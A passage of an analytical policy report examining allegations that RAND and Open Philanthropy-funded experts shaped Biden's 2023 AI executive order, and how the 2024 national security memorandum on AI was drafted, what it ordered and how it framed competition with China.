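In December 2023, Politico published evidence that RAND had played a more direct role. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz wrote that Politico had reported that Alstott's team gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. Cruz added that, a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting.

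A RAND spokesperson described this work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two descriptions are similar, because a recommendation can be several pages of proposed text that officials then cut or rewrite. The disagreement is about how much of RAND's wording survived, which nobody can measure without the drafts. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that statement is only about him and does not rule out work by his staff.

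VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, also from December 2023, includes a further defence from Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's Meselson Center. The centre had just published a study on protecting model weights. Nevo said that neither he nor the centre had been involved in the order or known about it. He also said that giving research to policymakers "is literally what we do", and pointed out that the provisions on weights had already appeared in the voluntary commitments.

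Nevo was right about the weights, but the voluntary commitments contained neither the threshold of 10²⁶ operations nor the duty to report computing clusters, the parts of section 4 that most resemble what Matheny and Alstott had told Congress. He was also right that think tanks routinely send the government proposed language, and officials often ask for it. RAND's case was unusual because of the money behind the research and Matheny's connection to an AI company.

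Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. Politico reported that Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. In September, Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings. Hiday also said RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest, and he called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

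Hiday's answer deals with personal profit, but a trustee who owns no shares can still care how the company does. As a trustee, Matheny had a formal tie to one of the few developers likely to fall under section 4 while his staff were advising on it. This is probably the strongest fact behind the conflict-of-interest allegation, although it does not show that the tie changed RAND's advice. Three months before he joined the trust, Matheny had told Congress that companies should report large training runs.

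### What Cruz alleged and demanded

Cruz wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024, in the last weeks of the presidential campaign. He cited the drafts, Alstott's testimony, RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy, and Matheny's seats on the trust and on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government. He also noted that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

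Some of Cruz's claims were wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, though its main funders are Moskovitz and Tuna. He wrote that Matheny was a member of Anthropic's trust, but VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on December 31, 2023. He also wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing or considering an AI model, but the reporting duty applied only to companies planning exceptionally large models or owning exceptionally large computing clusters.

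Much of the letter was about speech. Cruz argued that the administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts and now wanted similar control over AI. As evidence of RAND's involvement, he cited two contracts from 2021 and 2022 under which RAND studied false information for the Department of Homeland Security. These contracts are not evidence about the order. Section 4 of the order gave no agency the power to decide what a model may say, and the tests that companies had to report were for dangerous abilities.

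Cruz gave RAND until September 27 to answer five requests, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists. He wanted:

- a detailed account of RAND's role in drafting the order
- the names of staff and advisers who had worked on it, of those RAND had since hired from the government, and of those another organisation had paid
- all federal grants and contracts since January 2021 related to AI or false information
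- a list of meetings with federal employees between June 1 and November 1, 2023
- all documents and research RAND had given the government since January 2021.

The meetings and documents would have been the most useful, because they could show who asked for RAND's help and what RAND sent. But Cruz was in the Senate minority and could not issue a subpoena on his own.

### The Horizon fellowships

The claim that donors chose the staff rests largely on Politico's October article. It reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows.

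Politico found fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI. Others worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, two congressional committees, and the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. A few days later in Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" influencing Washington. That goes too far, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, but critics could reasonably complain that Open Philanthropy's part in the program was less obvious.

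Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in selecting or placing the fellows.

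The record on how fellows were selected is mixed. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular view. Horizon's later description of the fellowship left out the sentence about catastrophic risks.

Most of this evidence concerns Congress, which is its main weakness as evidence about the order. The article appeared 17 days before Biden signed the order and did not identify a Horizon fellow on the White House staff. Cruz later cited a March 2024 *New York Post* report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the NSC, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Even if that report is right, people who held those posts in 2024 may not have worked on the 2023 order.

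### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Agencies can borrow people in this way under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, explains the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An agency may take staff from universities, state, local and tribal governments, federally funded research centres and some other non-profit organisations. The person must have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days and keeps the right to return to the same job or a similar one. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more.

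The agency and the home organisation negotiate how much of the cost the government covers, which can be all, some or none. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay more. If the government pays nothing, the home organisation's donors may in effect be paying the salary of someone who works on federal policy, but if it repays the whole salary, the home organisation only handles the payroll.

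Most borrowed staff serve on a "detail", which means they remain employees of their home organisation. An American Bar Association law journal article describes them as wearing "two hats" and says they may only advise, and cannot sign documents or issue policy. Others receive a temporary federal appointment and count as federal employees while it lasts.

Federal conflict-of-interest laws apply in both cases. For example, a borrowed employee may not take part in a matter in which they, their family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest, so a professor could not help decide on a grant to their own university. At least as OPM summarises it, the rule does not obviously cover the interests of the university's donors, so an official's compliance with the law may not resolve critics' concerns about donor ties.

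Nobody knows how widely agencies use the Act. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data. Borrowed staff made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce at the four agencies it examined, which checked candidates for conflicts of interest. GAO recommended that OPM collect better data, but OPM disagreed.

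Technology executives helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the Act, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, used the Act to fund staff in science offices. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Prabhakar for records about fellows in her office whose salaries came from the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit with ties to Schmidt.

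In July 2024, two months before he wrote to RAND, Cruz asked four agencies whether borrowed staff were carrying out the order. In his letter to Gina Raimondo (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he noted that agencies had met all the 180-day deadlines but had hired only 150 people for AI work. He listed four possible explanations in one sentence: agencies had hired more staff, paused other projects, given existing employees more to do, or borrowed people from outside. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, quoted that sentence without the first three explanations, which made borrowing look like the only one. The letter is a reasonable request for information, but the low number of new hires is not by itself evidence that donors were paying for the work.

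### How Matheny brought in Buchanan

The Washington Examiner reported on April 17, 2026, on records about Buchanan's move to the White House that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, who worked at the White House until June 2022, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan from CSET, Matheny's former think tank at Georgetown, to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

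Buchanan's arrangement differed from the fellowships because, through the reimbursement, taxpayers bore the cost of his White House work, though his pay came through Georgetown, whose think tank relied on Open Philanthropy funding. Georgetown kept paying him, which suggests that he was on a detail. If so, he could advise but not issue policy.

CSET depended almost entirely on one donor, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records the founding grant of $55 million over five years. In August 2021, after Matheny had left for the White House, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years. The Washington Examiner gives a total of $97 million between 2019 and 2021, while CSET announced total funding of more than $100 million. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had complete discretion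 over its research and recommendations.

These facts support a limited version of the claim that donors chose the staff. Open Philanthropy funded Matheny's think tank, and he later hired Buchanan, whose work he knew, from it. There is no evidence that the donor asked him to do so. Matheny also didn't appoint Buchanan special adviser for AI, the job Buchanan held while the White House drafted the order. Buchanan took that job in June 2023, when Matheny had been out of government for a year.

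### The alleged link to Anthropic

The Washington Examiner stressed Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. He joined the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan went to the White House. Buchanan then helped design export controls on chips, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Critics use these facts to link Anthropic to Buchanan through Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy and CSET.

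Open Philanthropy also had ties to Anthropic, which critics could have stressed more. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official responsible for both of the large CSET grants, was also one of Anthropic's four directors by October 2023. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic shares to charity, and in 2025 he transferred the shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charitable organisation.

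Buchanan argued in print in 2020, before Anthropic existed and before he joined the government, that computing power gave the United States leverage over China. This timing does not support the idea that Anthropic's interests explain his views. He and Anthropic's founders also drew on the same scaling research, which is a simpler explanation for their agreement about chips.

Buchanan's published work is weaker evidence against the suggestion that Open Philanthropy influenced him earlier. Open Philanthropy was already funding CSET when he made the argument, and he had put more weight on data before CSET existed. He attributes the change to the scaling research, which is plausible. Still, a donor can affect a debate without telling anyone what to think, by paying some people to study a subject full-time while others cannot.

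### Whether donors or companies dictated the policy

If donors or companies had dictated the order, their influence would probably have been clearest on licensing. Matheny and Alstott had both recommended it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's experts would push for a system that only the largest companies could afford. Biden's order contained no licensing requirement, which suggests that they did not dictate it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Defense Production Act powers he used only let the government collect information, and the drafters may have wanted more than the law allowed.

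The companies did not agree either. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought that limits on who could work on risky AI would protect the leading companies. The reporting rule cost large developers little and did not apply to small ones, so it was too mild to do much to help smaller companies or protect the leading ones.

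Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The Examiner reported no breach of the rules and acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors were dictating his opinions.

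The newspaper's more modest criticism was that wealthy donors gain a larger presence in policy discussions by supporting people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy could do this partly because the government had so few specialists. Zwetsloot told Politico that agencies and congressional offices should ideally have permanent experts, in part so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

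## How the 2024 memorandum was drafted and what it ordered

Biden commissioned the memorandum in section 4.8 of the executive order (Federal Register, 2023). He directed the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, to run an interagency process and submit a proposed memorandum to him within 270 days, by July 26, 2024. Biden signed the final version on October 24, 90 days after that deadline.

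Section 4.8 also required the memorandum, at a minimum, to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with safeguards for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, in some contexts, of foreigners, and to direct continued action against adversaries' use of AI. Biden had not asked for anything on data centres, visas or the theft of companies' secrets, but the final text covers all three. At some point in the year, the drafters expanded the memorandum from instructions for the military and intelligence agencies to include a strategy for the American AI industry.

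### Whether the memorandum was on time

On June 19, 2024, Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that he and his colleagues were working on the memorandum, which was "due at the end of July". He said they had met every earlier deadline in the order, so "we can't miss on July 26th". The order required only a draft by that date. In December, in CSIS's *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance* (2024), he told Gregory Allen that the administration had done "100 percent of those deliverables on time" and named the memorandum as one of them.

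His claim is true if Sullivan and Reed sent Biden a draft by July 26 and the White House then spent three months on it. There is no public record of when Biden received one. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), published on the day of the deadline, said federal agencies had completed all their 270-day tasks on schedule. It described five safety and security tasks, and the memorandum was not among them. The statement about agencies may not have been meant to cover the memorandum, since Biden had assigned it to two members of his own staff.

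The other evidence is thin. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) includes a photograph of Biden at an Oval Office briefing on AI that July, which fits with his having received a draft but does not prove it. In an undated trade article, *Presidential Memo to Outline AI as National Security Risk*, the memorandum was expected to reach Biden's desk by early October. Taken literally, that would mean Sullivan and Reed missed the deadline, but journalists also use "reach the president's desk" for a final version that is ready to sign.

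On October 30, the White House again said, in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), that agencies had finished on schedule all of the more than one hundred tasks due in the order's first year, and this time it listed the memorandum among the achievements. Buchanan's claim is therefore possible but unproven. Judged by its signing date, the memorandum was three months late.

### Evidence about the drafting

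Officials have described the drafting only in outline. The day before the release, two of them briefed reporters on condition of anonymity. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), one said the policy process had taken "the last year or so". A group of lawyers had worked alongside it, checking that agencies would comply with existing law and looking for new legal questions.

According to CSIS, Maher Bitar, a senior member of the NSC staff, said in June 2024 that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that part of it would stay secret. Officials also told the think tank that early Cold War strategy papers had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS cites NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a huge arms build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. When Allen raised the same comparison, Buchanan declined to put his team's work in the same category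 as those papers, but he said they had described AI as on a par with those earlier technologies.

Sullivan launched the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). He thanked colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the NSC for producing it. He did not mention the chief of staff's office, where Reed and Buchanan worked, even though Biden had given Reed joint charge of the project. The omission is weak evidence that the office did little, because Sullivan was speaking to military officers and intelligence professionals and had an obvious reason to thank their colleagues.

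Some of Sullivan's arguments closely resemble Buchanan's. In June, Buchanan contrasted AI, which private companies developed, with nuclear and space technology, which grew out of government work. Sullivan made the same contrast in October and also cited railway safety standards that let trains run faster, an example Buchanan repeated in December. Buchanan may have supplied both ideas, or the two men may have drawn on arguments that White House staff had been using for months.

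In July more than a dozen civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Sullivan and other officials to ask for robust safeguards in the memorandum, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily. Its sister site SpaceWar quotes a warning that using AI for national security could perpetuate racial, ethnic or religious prejudice. The final documents contain safeguards against bias, but the order had already called for protecting people's rights, so the letter may have changed little.

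It is still unknown who wrote the first draft, which departments objected to it and what changed between July and October.

### Why general-purpose models called for a new policy

According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum's premise is that progress at the frontier of AI will soon have significant effects on national security and foreign policy. At CSIS, Buchanan explained why officials could not handle AI as they had handled earlier inventions.

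Buchanan thought many officials understood frontier AI less well than earlier inventions, partly because private companies had paid for it. The Defense Department had funded inventions from nuclear weapons to the first microprocessors, and its officials had worked closely with the inventors, which helped them understand and influence the technology. With AI, Buchanan said, the government had "very little control over what companies put out". He did not want to reverse the shift to private funding. Allen estimated that the largest AI companies planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy in 2025, almost half the defence budget, and Buchanan asked him whether he wasn't glad that companies were paying instead of the government.

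The rest of his explanation was about a change in the technology, which he and Biden both called a "paradigm shift" within AI. The armed forces had long used supervised learning, in which people label examples, such as photographs of vehicles, and a program learns to label new ones. The newer general-purpose models are mostly based on the transformer, an algorithm introduced in 2017. Buchanan noted that neither he nor Allen had used the word "transformer" in the papers they wrote at Harvard, because it did not yet exist.

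Buchanan imagined defence officials answering that they had been doing AI for decades. He said they would be right, since their department had funded the field in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but that this experience was "not enough". An agency that has mastered narrow programs still has to learn how to buy, test and secure a general-purpose model that someone else built, and much of the memorandum deals with those problems.

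Sullivan put more weight on speed and uncertainty. Scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins by 2018, often after years of laboratory work, and within four years Google DeepMind had used AI to predict hundreds of millions. He said some experts expected AI to keep improving exponentially while others expected it to level off, and that he had to prepare for both. In his text, Biden leans towards the first view. He lists four causes of recent progress (better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger data sets) and finds "little sign of abating". He does not mention artificial general intelligence, although the trade article had called it a key motive for the memorandum.

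Biden also changed how the government identified the most advanced models. The order had used a fixed amount of computing power, 10²⁶ operations. The memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition still applies as the technology advances, and it covers a model that becomes highly capable with little computing power. But it is vague about which benchmarks count and how near the cutting edge a model must be. That would be a serious flaw in a rule that companies had to obey, but it matters less in instructions to agencies.

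### The orders and their deadlines

Biden attached deadlines to dozens of tasks in the memorandum, which the White House published without the classified annex. These were among the most important:

| Deadline | Responsible officials | Task |
|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2024 (30 days) | Defense Department and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Set up a working group on buying AI |
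| December 8, 2024 (45 days) | Chief AI officers of 11 agencies | Form a group to coordinate their policies |
| January 22, 2025 (90 days) | NSC staff and ODNI | Review how well intelligence priorities cover foreign threats to American AI |
| January 22, 2025 (90 days) | National security adviser | Bring agencies together to speed up visas |
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities |
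| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Energy Department | Seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | AI Safety Institute | Test at least two frontier models before release and issue guidance for developers |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | ODNI | Identify critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors could disrupt them |
| May 22, 2025 (210 days) | Working group on buying AI | Recommend changes to procurement rules |
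| July 21, 2025 (270 days) | AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Send the president their first annual reports on model tests |

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Only the first two tasks in the table came due while he was president, and the 90-day reviews were due two days after he left. Ambrose observed at the time that most of the work would be left to the discretion of the next administration. If Biden had signed on July 26, every task due within 150 days would have come due during his term, including the NSA's and the Energy Department's new tests. The three-month delay therefore left more of the work to the next administration, whether or not it broke the order's deadline. Donald Trump kept the memorandum in force for more than a year before replacing it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

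### The AI Safety Institute

The memorandum assigned several of its most important tasks to the AI Safety Institute, which was less than a year old. Vice President Harris had announced the institute in Britain around the time of the country's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that it "came out of the executive order", in which Biden had asked NIST for guidelines on testing AI. The institute was part of NIST, which does not regulate companies. Elizabeth Kelly moved from the White House to run the institute.

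In June 2024, Buchanan said the institute would publish its first guidance by the end of July, on subjects such as how to test whether a model increased the risk of biological weapons. The Commerce Department would then use the guidance to write the questions that developers had to answer under the Defense Production Act. Companies could ignore the guidance, but they might then have to tell the government what they had done instead.

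The institute met its deadline for releasing draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. Before Biden signed the memorandum, the institute had also made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Buchanan said at CSIS that the institute's staff, including Paul Christiano, had impressed the companies. He described Christiano as an inventor of some of the fundamental techniques in AI. He also said the models the companies had submitted included one that OpenAI had released days before he spoke.

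In the memorandum, Biden made the institute the main point of contact between the government and private AI developers. He gave it 180 days to seek early access to at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation". Its staff would test whether the models could:

- help with cyberattacks
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out harmful actions on their own
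- automate the development of other models with these abilities.

Before the model's release, the institute had to tell the developer and the national security adviser about any risks it found. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding to the developer and suggest what to do about it. The developer did not have to follow the suggestion.

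An official on the White House press call described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the AI Safety Institute. The *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, similarly treated it as formal authorisation. The word "charter" makes the AI Safety Institute sound more secure than it was, because a later president could withdraw Biden's instructions assigning it work and telling other agencies to respect its role. The order to test two models also demanded little that was new, since two companies had already agreed to take part. It mainly added a deadline and an annual report to the president.

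The institute also worked with its counterparts abroad. In November 2024, ten countries discussed shared technical standards in San Francisco at the first meeting of an international network of such bodies. Buchanan, who attended, said companies did not want 50 standards in the United States and 193 around the world.

### Classified tests

The institute's tests were unclassified, which limited what its staff could find out. For example, judging whether a model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon would work requires secret knowledge. Biden therefore gave the nuclear tests to the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and some of the cyber tests to the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects government networks.

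The Energy Department had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days of the memorandum and within 30 days of receiving the model. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, a version trained further in ways that might make it more dangerous. The second test matters because a thief or hostile customer could make the same changes. The department had already used its own facilities to test models for nuclear risks. All agencies that tested AI systems for safety had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days.

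Biden was more cautious about classified tests for chemical and biological weapons. He gave the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute 210 days to draw up a plan for them. The plan had to include ways to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development. Treaties ban both kinds of weapon, and testing whether a model can improve a pathogen could look very much like research into improving one.

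### Spies, visas and procurement

The private companies that had built frontier AI held secrets that foreign governments would want. In the memorandum, Biden called the most valuable of these "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a model's abilities. The main example is a model's weights. He told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, to consider whether a deal would give the buyer access to such information.

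Sullivan said the memorandum made threats to the AI industry "a top-tier intelligence priority" and would bring more money and staff. In the public text, however, Biden only asks NSC staff and ODNI to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend improvements. Sullivan may have been describing what he expected from the review, or the classified annex may go further. He also said officials would give AI developers timely warnings about hackers and spies. Companies had good reason to want this help. In 2022, according to CSIS, criminals stole chip designs from Nvidia, along with the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

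Biden declared that helping highly skilled foreigners to enter and work in the United States lawfully was a national security priority. He told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to attract experts in AI and chips. Sullivan, as national security adviser, had 90 days to convene agencies to look for ways to process visas faster, including by narrowing the criteria that trigger an extra security review. The president's economic advisers had 180 days to study the supply of AI talent at home and abroad. None of these measures could increase the number of green cards, and Sullivan asked Congress for more in his speech.

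Procurement was less glamorous but probably more important for the armed forces. An AI company that has never sold to the government may have no staff who understand federal contracting rules. Biden asked the working group on buying AI to propose simpler procedures, give more weight to a supplier's technical ability, and help agencies share systems. Sharing matters because general-purpose models cost much more to train and run than older, narrower ones. The group could only recommend changes to federal purchasing rules, and the council that writes those rules had to consider its recommendations. CSIS credits the White House with choosing the right problems but notes that officials had known about them for years and had struggled to make meaningful reforms.

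### Data centres and electricity

In the memorandum, Biden told the chief of staff's office to "coordinate efforts to streamline permitting, approvals, and incentives", with no deadline. Allen told Buchanan that it had directed the office to study what prevented companies from building more data centres and power supplies. Buchanan did not correct him, but the memorandum orders no such study. Biden separately asked the National Economic Council for an economic assessment within 180 days, which could cover computing and electricity.

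White House officials met the heads of AI, chip, data-centre and electricity companies in September 2024, before the memorandum was finished. Buchanan said they held the meeting early because they "knew it was coming". The administration also set up a task force on data-centre infrastructure. Buchanan said companies had since reported getting permits faster, and he said officials had achieved this without lowering environmental or labour standards. He gave no figures, and he was describing his own office's work.

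Sullivan warned that the United States risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. CSIS puts total American generating capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts, so another 300 would increase it by nearly a quarter. Buchanan said that demand for electricity had barely grown in 25 years, mostly because of greater efficiency, and that the country was out of practice at building new supply. Companies were ready to invest, so money was not the main obstacle.

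The chief of staff's office had limited means of helping, because state and local governments issue many of the permits and only Congress can provide new federal money. CSIS read the verb "coordinate" as a tacit admission of these limits. Biden could still show he cared about the subject by assigning it to his chief of staff instead of leaving it to the Energy Department.

### The companion framework

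The detailed rules for how agencies may use AI are in a companion document that the White House released on the same day as the memorandum, *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The memorandum is mostly about frontier models, but the framework applies to all kinds of AI, including older systems such as facial recognition. According to DataGuidance, it covers agencies' existing systems as well as new ones. A committee of deputy heads of departments approves the framework and can amend it without the president signing a new memorandum.

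Agencies may not use AI to unlawfully suppress free speech or to obstruct someone's right to a lawyer, officials said on the White House press call. FedScoop also lists some uses of AI to estimate casualties or detect people's emotional states among the banned uses. Agencies also may not remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because this covers informing the decision as well as executing it, an agency could not, for example, let software alone handle a critical step in warning the president of an attack.

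Other uses are allowed but count as "high-impact". These include any in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, safety, privacy or human rights. An agency must first weigh the benefits against the risks, check the quality of the data and test the system. It must also reduce unlawful discrimination, train the people who use the system and keep monitoring the results. CSIS reports that agencies had 180 days to adopt these practices.

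Each agency needed a chief AI officer, a board of senior officials to oversee AI, and an annual list of its high-impact uses. Biden also asked agencies to make sure their whistleblower protections covered problems with AI.

The framework does not ban autonomous weapons. On the press call, the reporter Katrina Manson asked whether the United States would support such a ban, noting that its forces were already using AI to help choose targets in the Middle East. The officials did not say yes or no, but referred her to an existing Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons and to a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 56 countries had endorsed by the end of October. Both set conditions under which armed forces may use such systems.

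### Exceptions and secrecy

The agencies that must follow the framework also decide when to make exceptions. A chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a high-impact use if they would cause "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", among other grounds. This officer works for the agency that wants to use the system and is also responsible for promoting AI there. CSIS reports that, among other limits, chief AI officers cannot delegate this power and must review every waiver each year. Those two rules make clear who is responsible for a waiver, but neither requires anyone outside the agency to assess it.

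Some of the bans are also narrower than they first appear. An official described them as applying to AI used "with intent or purpose" to do certain things, such as unlawfully suppressing speech. Such suppression was already illegal, and the bans might not cover a system that discourages protest as a side effect of legal surveillance.

Officials replied that clear rules have practical value even when they repeat the law. On the press call, one said agencies experiment less when they do not know what they are allowed to do. CSIS agrees, noting that civil servants often avoid new tools for fear of breaking a rule they do not know about. This is a good argument for writing the rules down, but it does not address the worry that an agency might exempt itself from them.

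Secrecy makes the waivers harder to judge. Biden told agencies to publish their guidance as far as possible, but their lists of high-impact uses go to agency heads and the national security adviser. In the memorandum, he listed the public's lack of information among the risks of using AI for national security. To address this, he gave privacy and civil liberties officials a role in each agency's oversight of AI and had them report through existing channels. Unlike outside critics, these officials can see classified material, but they too work for the agencies they oversee.

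On the call, Patrick Tucker of Defense One asked about errors, citing a new paper in which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned that commercial AI tools often raise false alarms, make things up and may rely on Americans' personal data. The officials answered that agencies must approve any system before using it on sensitive work, that they would begin with pilots, and that the Energy Department and others would run classified tests. They also mentioned a proposed rule to stop adversaries from buying Americans' data. These precautions are reasonable, but the officials did not say how many errors they would accept.

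### Voluntary testing

Companies could also refuse to let the government test their models. On the press call, a reporter called Garrett said that AI companies had fought a bill in California and seemed to prefer voluntary commitments, and asked whether the administration wanted to make them binding. An official said the administration was still working with Congress, and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments. Cliff Jurkiewicz, an executive at the technology company Phenom, complained in *Presidential Memo to Outline AI as National Security Risk* that the plan was closer to guidance than governance and left the largest companies to oversee themselves.

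Buchanan regarded the voluntary approach as a strength. He said companies wanted the tests because the government had expertise they lacked. Their engineers had told him they knew little about how AI and biology interact, whereas the government had long studied biological threats. Allen added that customers would probably come to expect a tested model, as car buyers expect a safety rating. Two leading companies had signed up voluntarily, which supports Buchanan's view.

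The arrangement was weakest when a test was most likely to matter, because a company that expected a bad result or was racing a competitor to release a model could decline to take part or ignore the institute's advice. The order's reporting rule partly closed this gap by requiring developers above the computing threshold to give the Commerce Department the results of their own safety tests. But the officials reading those results had no right to rerun the tests themselves.

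## Where competition with China appears in the two texts

Biden did not name China in the order or in the public text of the memorandum. His officials readily named it when they presented the memorandum in October 2024, and reporters described the document as a plan for staying ahead of China. Both texts mention foreign competitors, but Biden wrote about them very differently in the 2024 memorandum than in the 2023 order.

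### The language of the two documents

The table compares the full text of the order in the Federal Register with the public text of the memorandum from the White House. The order is about twice as long, so a word with the same count in both is about twice as common in the memorandum.

| Word | Order | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 0 |
| Adversary or adversaries | 1 | 2 |
| Competitors, meaning foreign states | 1 | 6 |
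| Leadership, meaning American leadership | 4 | 7, besides the title |
| Discrimination | 20 | 5 |

In the order, Biden used "competitors" for foreign states once, when he promised to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The word's two other uses refer to small companies that a dominant firm might drive out of the market. He mentioned adversaries only once, in the instructions for writing the memorandum.

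In the memorandum, Biden presented competitors mainly as a threat. He wrote that they "are working hard to catch up" and might soon fund research at a level American developers could not match without government support. He said they had used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to take American scientific knowledge. He warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it adopted AI too slowly.

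Biden still allowed for cooperation. The 2024 memorandum gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international rules on AI, including guidance on engaging with competitors. But this guidance was one line in a long list of tasks, while concern about losing the American lead runs through the opening sections.

Biden also warned in the memorandum that misuse of AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide", a danger he had not mentioned in the order. Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* notes the memorandum's many references to democratic principles and digital authoritarianism, and places them in the context of competition with China.

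The counts for civil rights are less informative. Biden mentioned civil rights 16 times in the memorandum and about as often in the order, which is longer. But in the memorandum the phrase always comes directly after "human rights", usually in a stock list that continues with civil liberties, privacy and safety, while in the order he gave civil rights their own section, with specific tasks. Mentions of discrimination fell from 20 in the order to 5 in the memorandum, which better shows how the subject matter changed.

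### What officials said about China

On a White House press call before the memorandum's release, an official warned that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". The official argued that American agencies had to move faster because China saw the same chance to modernise its armed forces and intelligence services. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) described the memorandum as an effort to preserve the American edge over China.

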